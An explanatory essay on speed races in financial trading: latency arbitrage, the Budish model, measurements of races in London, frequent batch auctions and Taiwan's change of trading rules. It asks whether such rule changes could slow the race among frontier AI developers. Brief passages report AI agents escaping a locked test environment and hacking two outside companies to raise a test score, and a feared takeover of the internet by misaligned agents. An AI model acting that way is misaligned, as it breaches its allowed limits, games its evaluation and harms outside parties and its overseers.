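# What ending speed races in financial trading can teach about slowing the race to build advanced AI

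## Two races for speed and the question that links them

High-frequency trading is the use of computers to buy and sell securities at very high speed. Firms compete to react to news first, and they now measure their advantages in millionths of a second. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) sums up the public debate. Defenders say high-frequency trading makes markets more efficient and more liquid, meaning easier to trade in without moving the price. Critics worry that it makes markets unstable and tilts them against investors who cannot afford the equipment. Some economists make the narrower complaint that much of the spending on speed is wasted and that exchange rules reward it. On that view, different rules would remove the reward, and several markets have tried such rules.

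The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are racing too, and many of their leaders think the race is going too fast. Whether they can learn anything from stock exchanges depends on how each race works.

### One small trade

An exchange matches people who want to buy a security with people who want to sell it. Most exchanges do this by keeping a list of standing orders, called the order book. A standing order is an offer to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price, and it stays on the list until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it.

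Suppose a trading firm places two standing orders in a company's shares, one to buy 100 shares at $9.99 and one to sell 100 at $10.01. The two-cent gap between the highest price a buyer is offering (the bid) and the lowest price a seller will accept (the ask) is the bid-ask spread. An investor who wants the 100 shares now pays $1,001 for them. If the investor sold them back a second later, they would receive $999. The $2 difference is the price of being able to trade at once, and it is how the trading firm makes money.

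The firm also takes a risk, because its offers stay open while prices elsewhere change. Suppose a related price jumps in Chicago, and every professional trader can see that the shares are now worth $10.05. The firm rushes to cancel its offer to sell at $10.01 before other firms can accept it, since the first to accept makes four cents a share, or $4 in all. Under continuous trading, the standard design, the exchange handles messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so the outcome depends on whose message arrives first. Latency is the time between an event, such as the jump in Chicago, and the moment a trader's reaction to it reaches the exchange. Economists call the profit from winning such races latency arbitrage.

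Four dollars is very little, but the races are frequent. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) found about one a minute in each of the shares that make up the FTSE 100, an index of large companies listed in London. Races most often lasted between five and ten millionths of a second. Because there are so many, firms will pay large sums to win them. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) gives the example of Spread Networks, which in 2010 put $300 million into a fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago. The cable cut a signal's round trip from 16 thousandths of a second to 13, but faster links soon made it obsolete.

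The cable's customers paid for a three-millisecond lead over other people who were about to learn the same thing. Nobody learns anything about a business in that time. As Budish points out, a company reports its earnings about once every eight billion milliseconds, usually when the market is closed.

### What it is worth to know first

Economists could analyze such purchases long before the cable. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguished the private value of information, which is what it is worth to the person who has it first, from the social value, which is what it is worth to everybody that the information comes out sooner. The private value can be very large even when the social value is close to zero.

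Hirshleifer's example, restated here in terms of weather, is an imaginary community in which each member has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if the weather is good or 80 if it is bad. Everyone puts the chance of good weather at 60%. Members can trade promises of next year's corn. A promise that pays one unit only in good weather costs 0.3 units of today's corn. One that pays only in bad weather, when corn will be scarce, costs 0.5.

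Now suppose one member learns in secret that the weather will be good. The 80 units due in bad weather will never arrive, but because nobody else knows this, the member can still sell a promise of them for 40 units of today's corn. Those 40 units buy promises of another 133 in good weather. The informed member ends up with 333 units instead of 200, and all the extra units come from the neighbours' shares. Had the whole community heard the news together, prices would have adjusted at once and everyone would still have had 200 units. Hirshleifer concludes that the community should pay a forecaster nothing to tell them all.

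Early news has some use to society once people can act on it. In a second version of the example, each member can trade one unit of today's corn for 2.5 extra units next year, but must choose beforehand whether the extra corn will come in good weather or in bad. At current prices everyone chooses bad weather. If they all knew the weather would be good, they would switch, and each would have 202.5 units instead of 200. A member who alone had the news would have 337.5, a gain of 137.5 units compared with 2.5 each when everyone knows. That member would not make the useful switch, because bad-weather corn still sells for more at the old prices.

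More competition doesn't necessarily reduce the waste, and differences of opinion can increase it. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to stage and would reveal which horse is fastest, information worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure of winning expects to make $90 from the result, too little to pay for the race alone. But several owners who are each sure of their own horse will split the cost, even though they can't all be right, and society loses $95.

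Trading on a few milliseconds' notice is very close to the first version of the corn example. The news is about to reach everyone, and no company builds a different factory because its share price adjusted three milliseconds sooner. AI research is harder to classify. Hirshleifer called advance knowledge of something that time will reveal anyway "foreknowledge", and distinguished it from "discovery", which means finding things that stay hidden until somebody looks for them, such as the properties of a new alloy. A better way to train an AI model is a discovery. For any one company, though, it also partly resembles foreknowledge, since a rival may well find the same method some months later.

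The 1971 paper reaches no general conclusion about whether people invest too much in discoveries. Economists have usually held that companies do too little research, because an inventor captures only part of the benefit. Hirshleifer added an opposing force. An invention improves what people can produce, but it also moves wealth around as prices adjust, and whoever knows of it first can profit from both effects. Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin and spent years failing to enforce the patent, might have done better by speculating in cotton land. The two effects have no fixed relation in size, so when a discovery improves production, investment in it may or may not be excessive. The argument therefore gives a reason to suspect that a research race is wasteful, but falls well short of proving it.

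### Side effects and the choice of rules

An externality is an effect of a decision on people who had no part in it, which the person deciding has little reason to consider. Factory smoke is the textbook case. A newer case, from July 2026, involves AI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The agents were trying to score higher on a test of cybersecurity skills that had nothing to do with those companies.

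Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired result and works out which rules would lead self-interested people to bring it about. For example, a parent who wants two children to share a cake evenly can let one cut and the other choose. Neither child has to be generous, and the parent doesn't have to measure anything. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) treats the proposed repair of stock exchanges as a clear example of the approach. More competition among fast traders had not removed their profits and had only raised the speed needed to earn them. The repair therefore targets the incentive to race and leaves as much of the rest of the market as possible unchanged.

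### The frontier developers in late 2026

A frontier developer is a company building the most capable general AI models. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the four biggest. Meta and Microsoft also have large efforts. Chinese developers are behind the American leaders, but Axios reports that they are closing the gap with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

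Leaders of all four of the biggest companies have endorsed a slower pace, but they say competition with one another keeps them from simply adopting one. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, describes every company and country as being under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive also expects Chinese projects to pull ahead if American companies together slow down by more than their lead over China (Amodei, 2026).

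A company can slow down alone, at least briefly. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks without waiting for anyone else. But a company acting alone cannot make its rivals slow down, and it may lose part of its lead.

### The question

In trading, a rule change can remove the reward for a tiny lead without banning anyone from being fast. For instance, an exchange can collect the orders that arrive within a short interval and execute them together. A firm can still buy the fastest cable available, but arriving a few microseconds before its rivals will seldom earn it anything. Can any rule do the same for AI? It would have to reduce what a developer gains from being ahead of its rivals enough that a developer acting in its own interest would choose to take more time, without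 reducing what it earns by making something useful.

The argument that exchanges can teach us something about the AI race still has to be tested. It draws on research about the rules of exchanges and research about competition between AI developers. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) comes close to joining the two. It connects speed races and batch auctions with alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. However, it focuses on AI agents that operate under a market's rules and may learn to race or hold back depending on which the rules reward, while the companies that build those agents are in a different contest.

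Two differences may weaken the comparison. Every order on an exchange passes through one system, and whoever runs that system can decide how it treats time. AI developers have no shared system like this. An AI developer can also use its best model to help it win the next race, whereas winning one race does not make a trading firm faster in the next. Axios reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.

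Faster AI development also has some value to the public, which is hard to say of a share price that adjusts three milliseconds early. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits commercial competition with driving progress and giving people choice. These companies are describing their own product, but if they are even partly right, a rule that slowed everyone would hold back real public benefits, which a batch auction does not.

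The AI race could also do more harm. A wasteful race between trading firms costs money. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of badly aligned agents, more capable than the ones that escaped in July, could take over the entire internet.

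## How continuous trading creates a speed race, and what it costs

Trading firms still make easy profits by accepting rivals' out-of-date offers, even though competition usually erodes such profits. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue that these profits come from the way exchanges handle orders and will last as long as continuous trading does.

Exchanges treat time as continuous and process orders one at a time, so a lead of any size counts. Even if ten firms with identical equipment learned the news at the same instant, one firm's order would be processed first, and that firm would take the whole profit. Trading floors had similar rules, but human brokers couldn't act on a millionth-of-a-second lead.

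### The model

The model has one security and one public signal. The signal always shows exactly what the security is worth, everyone sees it at the same moment, and anyone who holds the security can sell it at that value for free. These assumptions deliberately favor the market. Older theories explain the bid-ask spread partly by private information. A firm that quotes prices to anyone will sometimes trade with somebody who knows more than it does, so it charges everyone a little extra to cover the loss. In this model nobody knows more than anybody else, so one might expect competition between quoting firms to push the spread to zero.

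Investors arrive at random times, each wanting to buy or sell one share for reasons unrelated to the news. One trading firm quotes prices for them, offering to buy slightly below the security's value and sell slightly above it. Several other firms watch the signal. When the value jumps, the quoting firm races to cancel its old quote, and the other firms race to snipe it by trading at the outdated price before it is canceled.

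The quoting firm usually loses this race even when it is as fast as everybody else, because it is one firm against several. With N equally fast firms, it wins one race in N.

Two conditions determine where the market settles. Let h be half the bid-ask spread, which is what an investor pays on a single trade. Suppose that i investors arrive each minute and that the value jumps j times a minute by an amount J. A successful sniper gains J − h on each share, the size of the jump less the half-spread. The first condition is:

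i × h = j × (J − h)

The left side is what investors pay each minute. The right side is the prize, the total value of winning every race. Investors pay the whole prize even though a fast quoting firm sometimes cancels in time and so loses less than the full amount. That firm could snipe instead, so it will quote prices only if quoting earns as much as sniping. Its revenue from investors must therefore cover both its losses and the sniping profits it gives up, which together equal the whole prize.

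The second condition concerns spending on speed. If being fast costs each firm c a minute, then:

N × c = j × (J − h)

The market settles at this number of firms because more would join if racing were profitable, and some would leave if it lost money. Together, the firms therefore spend the entire prize on trying to win it. In the full model, jumps vary in size and only those larger than the half-spread set off a race, but the reasoning is the same.

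### An example in cents

Suppose that nine investors arrive each minute, that the price jumps by 10 cents once a minute, and that speed costs each firm 3 cents a minute. The first condition becomes 9h = 10 − h, so the half-spread, h, is 1 cent. A share worth $10.00 has a bid of $9.99 and an ask of $10.01. If its value jumps to $10.10, a sniper who buys at $10.01 makes 9 cents. Jumps come once a minute, so the prize is 9 cents a minute, and three firms spending 3 cents each use up all of it.

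| Cents per minute | Quoting firm | Each of the two other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from investors | +9 | 0 |
| Sniping gains or losses | −6 | +3 |
| Cost of speed | −3 | −3 |
| Profit | 0 | 0 |

The quoting firm wins one race in three, so on average it loses 6 cents a minute to the two snipers, who make 3 cents each. After paying for speed, all three firms break even. Investors pay 9 cents a minute, and the firms together spend the same amount on equipment that gives none of them an advantage over the others.

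No other spread would last. At a half-spread of 2 cents, the quoting firm would collect 18 cents from investors and lose about 5 to snipers. Its profit of about 13 cents would be far more than a sniper could make, so rivals would offer better prices to take its business. At half a cent, it would collect 4.5 cents and lose more than 6, so it would do better to stop quoting and snipe instead.

The three firms would be better off if they all agreed to stay slow. They would still race, but with free equipment, and each would keep its 3 cents a minute. But a firm that broke the agreement would win every race. It would make 9 cents, pay 3 for speed and keep 6, while the other two made nothing. Each firm therefore buys speed whatever it expects the others to do, and all three end up with zero. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

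Sniping also makes large trades more expensive. A sniper will take every share on offer at the old price, whereas most investors want only a few. If only three of the nine investors want a second share, the quoting firm has fewer customers from whom to recover the same kind of loss. The condition for that second share is therefore 3h = 10 − h, and its half-spread rises to 2.5 cents.

### Faster equipment and an unchanged prize

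The first condition doesn't depend on how fast the firms are. If all three firms replace their cables with links a thousand times faster, investors still arrive nine times a minute, the price still jumps by 10 cents, and the prize is still 9 cents. The prize doesn't depend on what the equipment costs either. If speed costs 4.5 cents a minute, two firms will race instead of three, and if it costs 1 cent, nine will. In both cases, the firms spend 9 cents a minute in total.

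When news is more frequent, at two jumps a minute, the half-spread rises to about 1.8 cents and the prize to about 16 cents, enough to support five firms.

Budish and colleagues tested these ideas on two investments that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract (an agreement to trade at a fixed price on a later date) traded in Chicago, and the other is a fund whose shares trade in New York. Their prices move almost perfectly together over a day, an hour or even a minute, but not over very short periods, because each has its own order book and nothing makes the two books change at the same instant. In an earlier draft of the paper, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) put the correlation between their price movements in 2011 at about 0.09 over ten milliseconds and 0.007 over one, where 1 means moving in step and 0 means no relation.

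Each gap between the prices is a trading opportunity. On the afternoon of 9 August 2011, for example, the futures price jumped by about 2.5 index points before the fund's price reacted, and the first trader to buy the fund and sell the futures could profit from the difference. The 2013 draft counts about a thousand such opportunities a day, worth roughly $300 each, or some $75 million a year in total.

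As firms became faster, the median duration of the opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. Over the same years, the median profit stayed close to 0.08 index points per unit traded. The number of opportunities rose and fell, almost entirely because of changes in market volatility. Budish and colleagues conclude that these profits are better thought of as a constant of the market's design than as an inefficiency that competition removes.

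The speed of light limits how much time a firm can save on a given route. Light takes about 8 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to New York and back, and by 2013 microwave links had cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds. Firms then looked for other ways to save time. Aquilina and colleagues mention trading programs that run on specialised hardware, and property next to exchanges and even on their roofs.

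Making the exchange itself faster can help the firm that quotes prices as well as the firms that snipe. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) describes a model by the economists Menkveld and Zoican in which a quoting firm on a faster exchange can replace an old price sooner, but loses the protection it had when ordinary investors' orders were already waiting in the queue. In this model, a faster exchange widens the spread only when news is frequent compared with the arrival of ordinary investors.

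### Counting races in London

One pair of investments reveals little about markets as a whole, and for years nobody could measure speed races in the rest. Researchers normally work with records of the order book, which contain every order that joined the list, left it or led to a trade. A firm that tries to snipe a quote but arrives too late doesn't change the order book, so researchers can see from these records who won but not that there was a race.

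But exchanges do send the losers a reply. An order to be filled immediately or not at all comes back as expired, and a firm that tries to withdraw a quote after someone has traded against it gets a message that it was too late to cancel. Aquilina and colleagues looked for those replies. Britain's financial regulator, where two of the three worked, used its legal powers to obtain all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages concerning 350 large companies that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other over nine weeks in the autumn of 2015.

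The study counts a race when at least two participants act on the same share at the same price, at least one of them tries to trade, and at least one succeeds while another fails. They must also act at the same time. Because no two messages arrive at exactly the same instant, the study treats them as simultaneous if the second arrived too soon to be a response to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed at least 29 more to react. A message that arrived sooner than that must have been a response to something else, presumably the same news that prompted the first. The study never treats messages more than 500 microseconds apart as simultaneous.

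By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100 had 537 races a day. If messages had arrived at random, there would have been at most about four. The winner's margin over the first loser was most often between 5 and 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. Margins were so small that in about 4% of races the first message to reach the exchange lost, because the exchange's own computers took slightly varying times to pass messages along.

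Races in each FTSE 100 share lasted less than a twentieth of a second a day in total, yet they accounted for about 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of the races. The same firms also made most of the losing attempts, as one would expect if several closely matched firms kept racing one another and no one else was fast enough to compete.

In the worked example, which uses the simplest version of the model, a fast firm quotes the prices, but in London, firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the volume that traders took in races, and they seldom tried to cancel their quotes. The model can account for this. A slow firm that quotes the same 1-cent half-spread collects 9 cents a minute from investors and loses all 9 to snipers, but it has no equipment to pay for, so it breaks even just as a fast firm does.

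Real news is also less clear than the model's perfect signal. About a fifth of races left the winner with a loss one second later. Some races may not involve news at all. In about 12% of races, somebody had posted a more attractive price within the previous 100 microseconds. This fits a theory in which a large investor's trading program makes a generous offer and fast firms race to accept it. Most races began without such an offer, which suggests the trigger came from outside the share's own order book.

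### What the races cost

An average race was worth about £2. Aquilina and colleagues divided all race profits by the value of all trading and got 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or about 42 pence on a £10,000 trade. They call this a tax because investors pay it through wider spreads, and they think it is too small for ordinary households to worry about when saving for retirement. A large fund that trades £1 billion of shares pays about £42,000.

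Direct evidence shows that firms quoting prices bear the cost first. After allowing for how prices moved over the next ten seconds, these firms earned an average of 0.24 basis points on what they traded outside races and lost an average of 1.83 basis points in races. The six fastest firms lost nearly as much in races as other firms did when quoting.

If no one could snipe, quoting firms would not need to recover these losses from investors. Using its model, the study estimates that the cost of liquidity (what investors pay to trade at once) would then fall by 17%. Race profits equal 0.53 basis points of trading volume outside races, and the average investor pays a half-spread of just over 3 basis points, so races account for about a sixth of the half-spread. In the worked example, the spread would fall to zero because sniping is the only reason to charge one. Actual quoting firms also charge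 part of the spread because they face traders with private information, and that part would remain.

This is a prediction about a market with different rules. It assumes that quoting firms would pass the whole saving on to investors. It also leaves out the minimum price step that exchanges impose. Where the spread is already one step wide, it cannot narrow, and investors would instead benefit from larger quantities being offered at the quoted prices.

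The estimate depends heavily on how close together messages must be to count as a race. The possible saving is 7% with a limit of 50 microseconds and 42% with a limit of 3 milliseconds. The longer limit catches races between well-equipped firms that are slightly behind the leaders, but it is also more likely to include firms that were responding to different things. Any limit misses some contests, because a firm that can see it is too late has no reason to send a message. When one firm is that far ahead, it is debatable whether the news was public at all.

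Daily race profits in London rose and fell closely with the amount of trading, so the study estimates worldwide profits by applying London's rate to other countries' trading volumes. This gives about £60 million a year for Britain and, using 2018 volumes, about $5 billion for the world's stock markets. The world total ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how a race is defined. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, the central estimate was between $6.5 billion and $7 billion.

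Races may be more or less common in other countries' markets than in London's. American shares trade on many exchanges, so a price change on one can leave outdated quotes on the others, which should produce more races. The total leaves out currencies, government bonds, futures and options, many of which have the close price links that cause races.

### Newer evidence

*The World's Fastest Matching Engine Algorithm* (2026), a paper on the software that pairs buyers with sellers, still uses the $5 billion estimate from five years earlier to show how much money is at stake. It puts American share trading in 2025 at about $1.1 trillion a day, roughly half of it on exchanges. At London's rate, that half would produce almost $6 billion of race profits a year, about twice what the 2021 study calculated for American exchanges in 2018. Trading has grown enough that $5 billion is probably too low for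 the world today, if London's rate from 2015 still holds. That is a large assumption, since firms, exchanges and their equipment have all changed.

Better estimates would require the same kind of data from other markets, which few researchers can get. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examined futures trading in Chicago and found orders reaching the exchange within microseconds of one another. Races are the leading explanation, but the study could not confirm it because the public data feed doesn't include failed attempts. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) notes the same limitation and adds that there must be more racing than public data show.

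Many dark pools, which are private trading venues that don't display their orders, take their prices from a public exchange. According to *Sharks in the Dark* (2023), Markets Media's summary of research published by the Bank for International Settlements, this makes them especially vulnerable because a dark pool may briefly keep using an old price after the exchange's price moves, and a fast firm can trade at it. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a finding that high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of dark-pool trades at out-of-date prices. The sums may be modest, though. An earlier study of British dark pools put the potential profits at about £4.2 million a year.

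### Waste and transfers

The $5 billion includes transfers between traders, so it doesn't measure how much society wastes on speed. When a pension fund pays a slightly wider spread and a trading firm pockets the difference, the firm gains what the fund loses, which economists call a transfer. Waste occurs when people use up something valuable to win the transfer, such as the labour of engineers who could have built something useful.

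In the model, the whole prize is wasted because new firms keep joining the race until no profit is left. Real firms may keep some of it. Suppose only three firms in the worked example can get space for their antennas, and speed costs each of them 1 cent a minute instead of 3. Investors still pay 9 cents a minute. Together the firms spend 3 cents on equipment and keep 6, so one third of the prize is wasted and two thirds is a transfer from investors to firms.

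Six firms dominate the race in London, which suggests that it is hard to join, but this does not show how much of their race profits they kept after paying for speed. Aquilina and colleagues measured what firms gained by winning and had no figures for what they spent on being fast. Some of that spending is a transfer to exchanges, as fees for faster connections and data. The waste is therefore smaller than the race profits by an unknown amount. Wider spreads presumably also discourage some investors from trading, and race profits do not include that loss.

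The distinction matters for judging a reform, because a rule that only moved the profit from being fastest from trading firms to investors would perhaps be fairer but would save no resources. Removing that profit would bring the same gain in fairness and also save resources, since firms would have no reason to spend money pursuing it.

### The defence of fast trading

Trading firms reject much of this criticism. In 2016 Bill Harts, head of the Modern Markets Initiative, a lobby group for high-frequency traders, called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". The group's members had an obvious interest in denying it, and the London data have since shown that races account for about a fifth of trading. But there is a more serious defence, and much of the evidence for it comes from academic economists.

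Computers have made trading cheaper. Until the 1990s, people handled most trades, and investors paid much more for the service. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the early evidence on computer trading as largely favourable, with spreads narrowing and quoted prices becoming more informative. Fast firms can also quote better prices because they can withdraw them quickly when something changes, while a slow firm has to charge more for the risk of leaving an offer open.

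The other main benefit is price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect what people know. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) reviews several studies of it. In one, high-frequency traders tended to buy before lasting price rises, sell before lasting falls, and trade against temporary pricing errors. In another, prices adjusted to market-wide news faster on days when high-frequency traders were more active.

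Budish and colleagues accept that spreads have fallen since computers took over, but they argue that spreads are still wider than they need to be, given the computers that firms already have. It is also hard to credit the latest equipment for the fall in trading costs, since most of it seems to have come before the late 2000s, when firms were still saving whole milliseconds.

As for price discovery, the news that starts a race is already public. The quoting firm would have to change its price even if sniping were impossible, or it would go on offering shares for less than they were worth. Investors might wait a few milliseconds longer for the correct price, a delay with almost no social cost in Hirshleifer's sense. The defence is stronger where a firm works out something that others have not noticed, because it then adds information the market lacked.

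Much of the disagreement comes from treating high-frequency trading as a single activity. Two of London's six fastest firms won 28% of the races and supplied 31% of the volume traded in them, so they were quoting prices on a large scale as well as sniping. The other four won 54% of the races but supplied only 11% of the volume. Evidence that computers improve markets by quoting good prices therefore supports the first two firms' business much more than the other four's.

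The critics also have a stake in the argument, though an intellectual one. Budish helped to develop the model, measure the races in London and propose the batch auctions that would replace continuous trading. He and his coauthors on the London study declare no financial interest in the subject, and they planned to publish their code so that others could repeat the work. Others could measure the races more accurately by repeating it, but finding out whether investors would pay less without the races requires changing an exchange's rules.

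## Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, which collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second or a full second, and execute them together at a single price. With one auction a second, each American stock would have 23,400 auctions in a trading day.

Some older proposals for batching called for only a few auctions a day. Budish and colleagues prefer very short intervals between auctions because they want to disturb the rest of the market as little as possible, and they think ordinary investors might not notice the difference.

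### One auction, step by step

During the interval, traders can send, change or withdraw orders, and nobody sees anyone else's. When the interval ends, the exchange adds up how many shares buyers want and sellers offer at each price, and chooses the price at which the most shares can change hands. Everyone who trades gets that price.

Suppose six orders arrive in one interval. Buyer A wants 200 shares and will pay up to $10.02. Buyers B and C want 100 each and will pay up to $10.01. Seller D offers 100 shares for at least $9.99, seller E offers 200 for at least $10.01, and seller F offers 100 for at least $10.03.

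| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.03 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| $10.02 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| $10.01 | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| $10.00 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| $9.99 | 400 | 100 | 100 |

The price is $10.01. A was willing to pay more, so A gets all 200 shares and saves a cent on each. D receives two cents a share more than its minimum, E sells everything at exactly $10.01, and F sells nothing. That leaves 100 shares for B and C, who bid the same price and want 200 between them. The exchange gives them 50 each, even if B's order arrived long before C's. Under continuous trading, B would have been ahead in the queue.

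The exchange then publishes the result, and unfilled orders can go into the next auction.

### Why a small lead stops paying

Suppose the exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds. A fast firm needs 0.2 milliseconds to react to news, and a slower firm needs 0.3. If the news breaks more than 0.3 milliseconds before the auction, both firms can adjust their orders in time, and it doesn't matter which does so first. If it breaks less than 0.2 milliseconds before, neither can. Speed helps only when the news breaks between 0.2 and 0.3 milliseconds before the auction, because then only the fast firm can react in time.

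That window is 0.1 milliseconds long, the same as the fast firm's lead. If the lead is d, the interval is T, and news is equally likely to break at any moment, the lead helps with a fraction d/T of all news. Here that is 0.1%, compared with 100% under continuous trading.

A firm deciding whether to buy speed would compare this small advantage with the cost. In the worked example of the race, the price jumps by 10 cents (J) once a minute (j), and speed costs a firm 3 cents a minute (c). With almost no sniping to pay for, the spread would be close to zero, so a firm that was alone in buying speed would make about 10 cents a share on each jump it could exploit. Speed is worth buying only if:

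(d / T) × j × J > c

The left side comes to 0.01 cents and the right side is 3 cents. A lead of 0.1 milliseconds would pay for itself only if the auctions were less than about a third of a millisecond apart.

Batching also forces fast firms to compete on price. Suppose a slow firm is offering 100 shares at $10.01 when news during the window raises their value to $10.10. Under continuous trading, the first sniper would buy them at $10.01. In the auction, if one fast firm bids $10.01 and another bids $10.05, the second gets the shares. Each has a reason to outbid the other until the price reaches $10.10. The slow firm then receives the full value of its shares, including the 9 cents a share that a sniper would have made. A fast firm can profit from news in the window only if it has no equally fast rival.

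More speed can therefore make an auction more competitive. *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (Haas, Khapko and Zoican, 2021) models a market in which faster trading brings more snipers into each auction, and their bidding against one another narrows spreads. Longer intervals between auctions also narrow spreads, so an exchange could use either approach.

The fraction d/T applies only if news breaks at random times. If a government agency always published its statistics a fraction of a millisecond before an auction, the fastest firm would benefit every time, and the exchange would have to move its auctions. The argument also depends on the news being public. If only one firm has worked something out, it faces no rival bidders, and its lead may last for many auctions.

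The races must also be small and frequent. A trading firm weighs the cost of speed against its average winnings over thousands of races, so an advantage that wins it one extra race in a thousand is worth very little. In a single race for $10 billion, the same 0.1% chance would be worth $10 million, and firms might well pay for it. Races to release AI models are few and large, so this condition is hard to meet in AI.

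### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The Taiwan Stock Exchange used batch auctions for its ordinary trading until 2020. Between 2010 and 2014 it shortened the interval between auctions in steps from 25 seconds to 5. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market improved overall as the interval shortened, using several measures of liquidity, stability and how well prices reflected information. But according to *Order Choices, Order Execution Quality and Trading Volume*, individual investors, who are less able to watch the market closely, became more cautious in their orders for large companies' shares as auctions became more frequent.

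On 23 March 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading. Taipei Times (2020) reported that it had been the only major market to run batch auctions throughout the day. The exchange wanted to trade as other major markets did and expected the change to improve efficiency and transparency. The timing was awkward for investors and researchers, because Taiwanese shares had just lost $340 billion in value in two weeks due to the pandemic.

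If the theory of sniping is right, the switch should have made it more expensive to quote prices. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, tested this on the 100 largest Taiwanese companies. They compared trading from November 2019 through January 2020 with trading from May through July 2020, leaving out the worst of the pandemic's market turmoil. To allow for the pandemic's other effects, they paired each company with a similar one in South Korea, where the pandemic had taken a similar course and trading rules had not changed.

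The study splits the cost of trading into two parts. The first is how far the price moves against the quoting firm in the 15 seconds after a trade, which includes losses to snipers. The second is what remains to cover the firm's other costs and profit. Before the switch, an investor who bought and later sold paid about 22.4 basis points, with 4.7 from the first part and 17.7 from the second. After the switch, the first part rose by 36% and the second fell by 11%, both compared with Korea. Quoting firms lost more to better-timed orders, as the theory predicts, but something else about continuous trading saved them money. Indriawan and colleagues suggest that firms may have found it easier to sell shares they didn't want to hold, or that competition between them increased.

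The study estimated that investors' trading costs rose by 5% overall. That figure is much less reliable than the 36%. The three estimates come from separate calculations, and applying the changes in the two parts of the cost to their starting figures gives almost no net change. The study also had to estimate spreads in the auction period from the orders left unfilled after each auction, because a batch auction has no standing quotes.

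Citadel Securities' *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than In Auctions?* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion. Citadel Securities is a large trading firm that makes money by quoting prices in continuous markets, so it has a stake in the answer. The firm compared the year before Taiwan's switch with the year after, using Hong Kong as a comparison to account for the pandemic. Its best evidence is that the number of shares on offer at the five best prices rose from about 600,000 to 1.3 million in Taiwan, with no such increase in Hong Kong.

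Citadel Securities' other evidence is weaker. The firm estimates spreads from how much prices moved over two minutes, but prices also move for reasons unrelated to spreads. The 18% fall in volatility it reports is the difference between a fall of about 5.5% in Taiwan and a rise of 12.5% in Hong Kong.

Both studies may be right about the number of shares on offer. Indriawan and colleagues counted only shares at the best price and found slightly fewer after the switch. Continuous trading may have made small orders a little more expensive and very large ones easier to fill.

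A third study's results favour continuous trading, mainly for smaller companies. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026) found that the switch clearly improved liquidity and pricing for small and medium-sized companies but only marginally affected the pricing of large ones. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

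This is compatible with the first study, because Indriawan and colleagues looked only at large companies. Even among those, trading costs rose mainly in the most heavily traded shares and did not change in the least traded third. Sniping is probably most common where trading is heaviest, so batching would help most there and could do harm where trading is thin. Citadel Securities disagrees here too, finding that the most traded shares gained most from the switch.

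Estimates of the change in trading volume depend heavily on the comparison used. The Taiwan Stock Exchange attributes a rise of more than 80% in the value of trading to continuous trading. Citadel Securities puts the increase at 15% after adjusting for trading in Hong Kong, and Indriawan and colleagues put it at about 6% after adjusting for trading in Korea. Indriawan and colleagues think much of the extra trading was sniping, though they could not observe it directly.

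Taiwan is still an imperfect test of the proposal. Its auctions were five seconds apart, fifty times the interval in a 100-millisecond design, and the exchange introduced new order types on the day it switched. Neither Indriawan and colleagues nor Citadel Securities measured what firms spent on speed, the waste that batching is meant to prevent.

### Batches alongside continuous trading

In Europe, batch auctions are called periodic auctions, and they compete with continuous trading in the same shares. *Periodic Auctions Book*, from Cboe, which runs exchanges in Europe and the United States, advertises auctions that favour large orders over fast ones and last for a random length of time.

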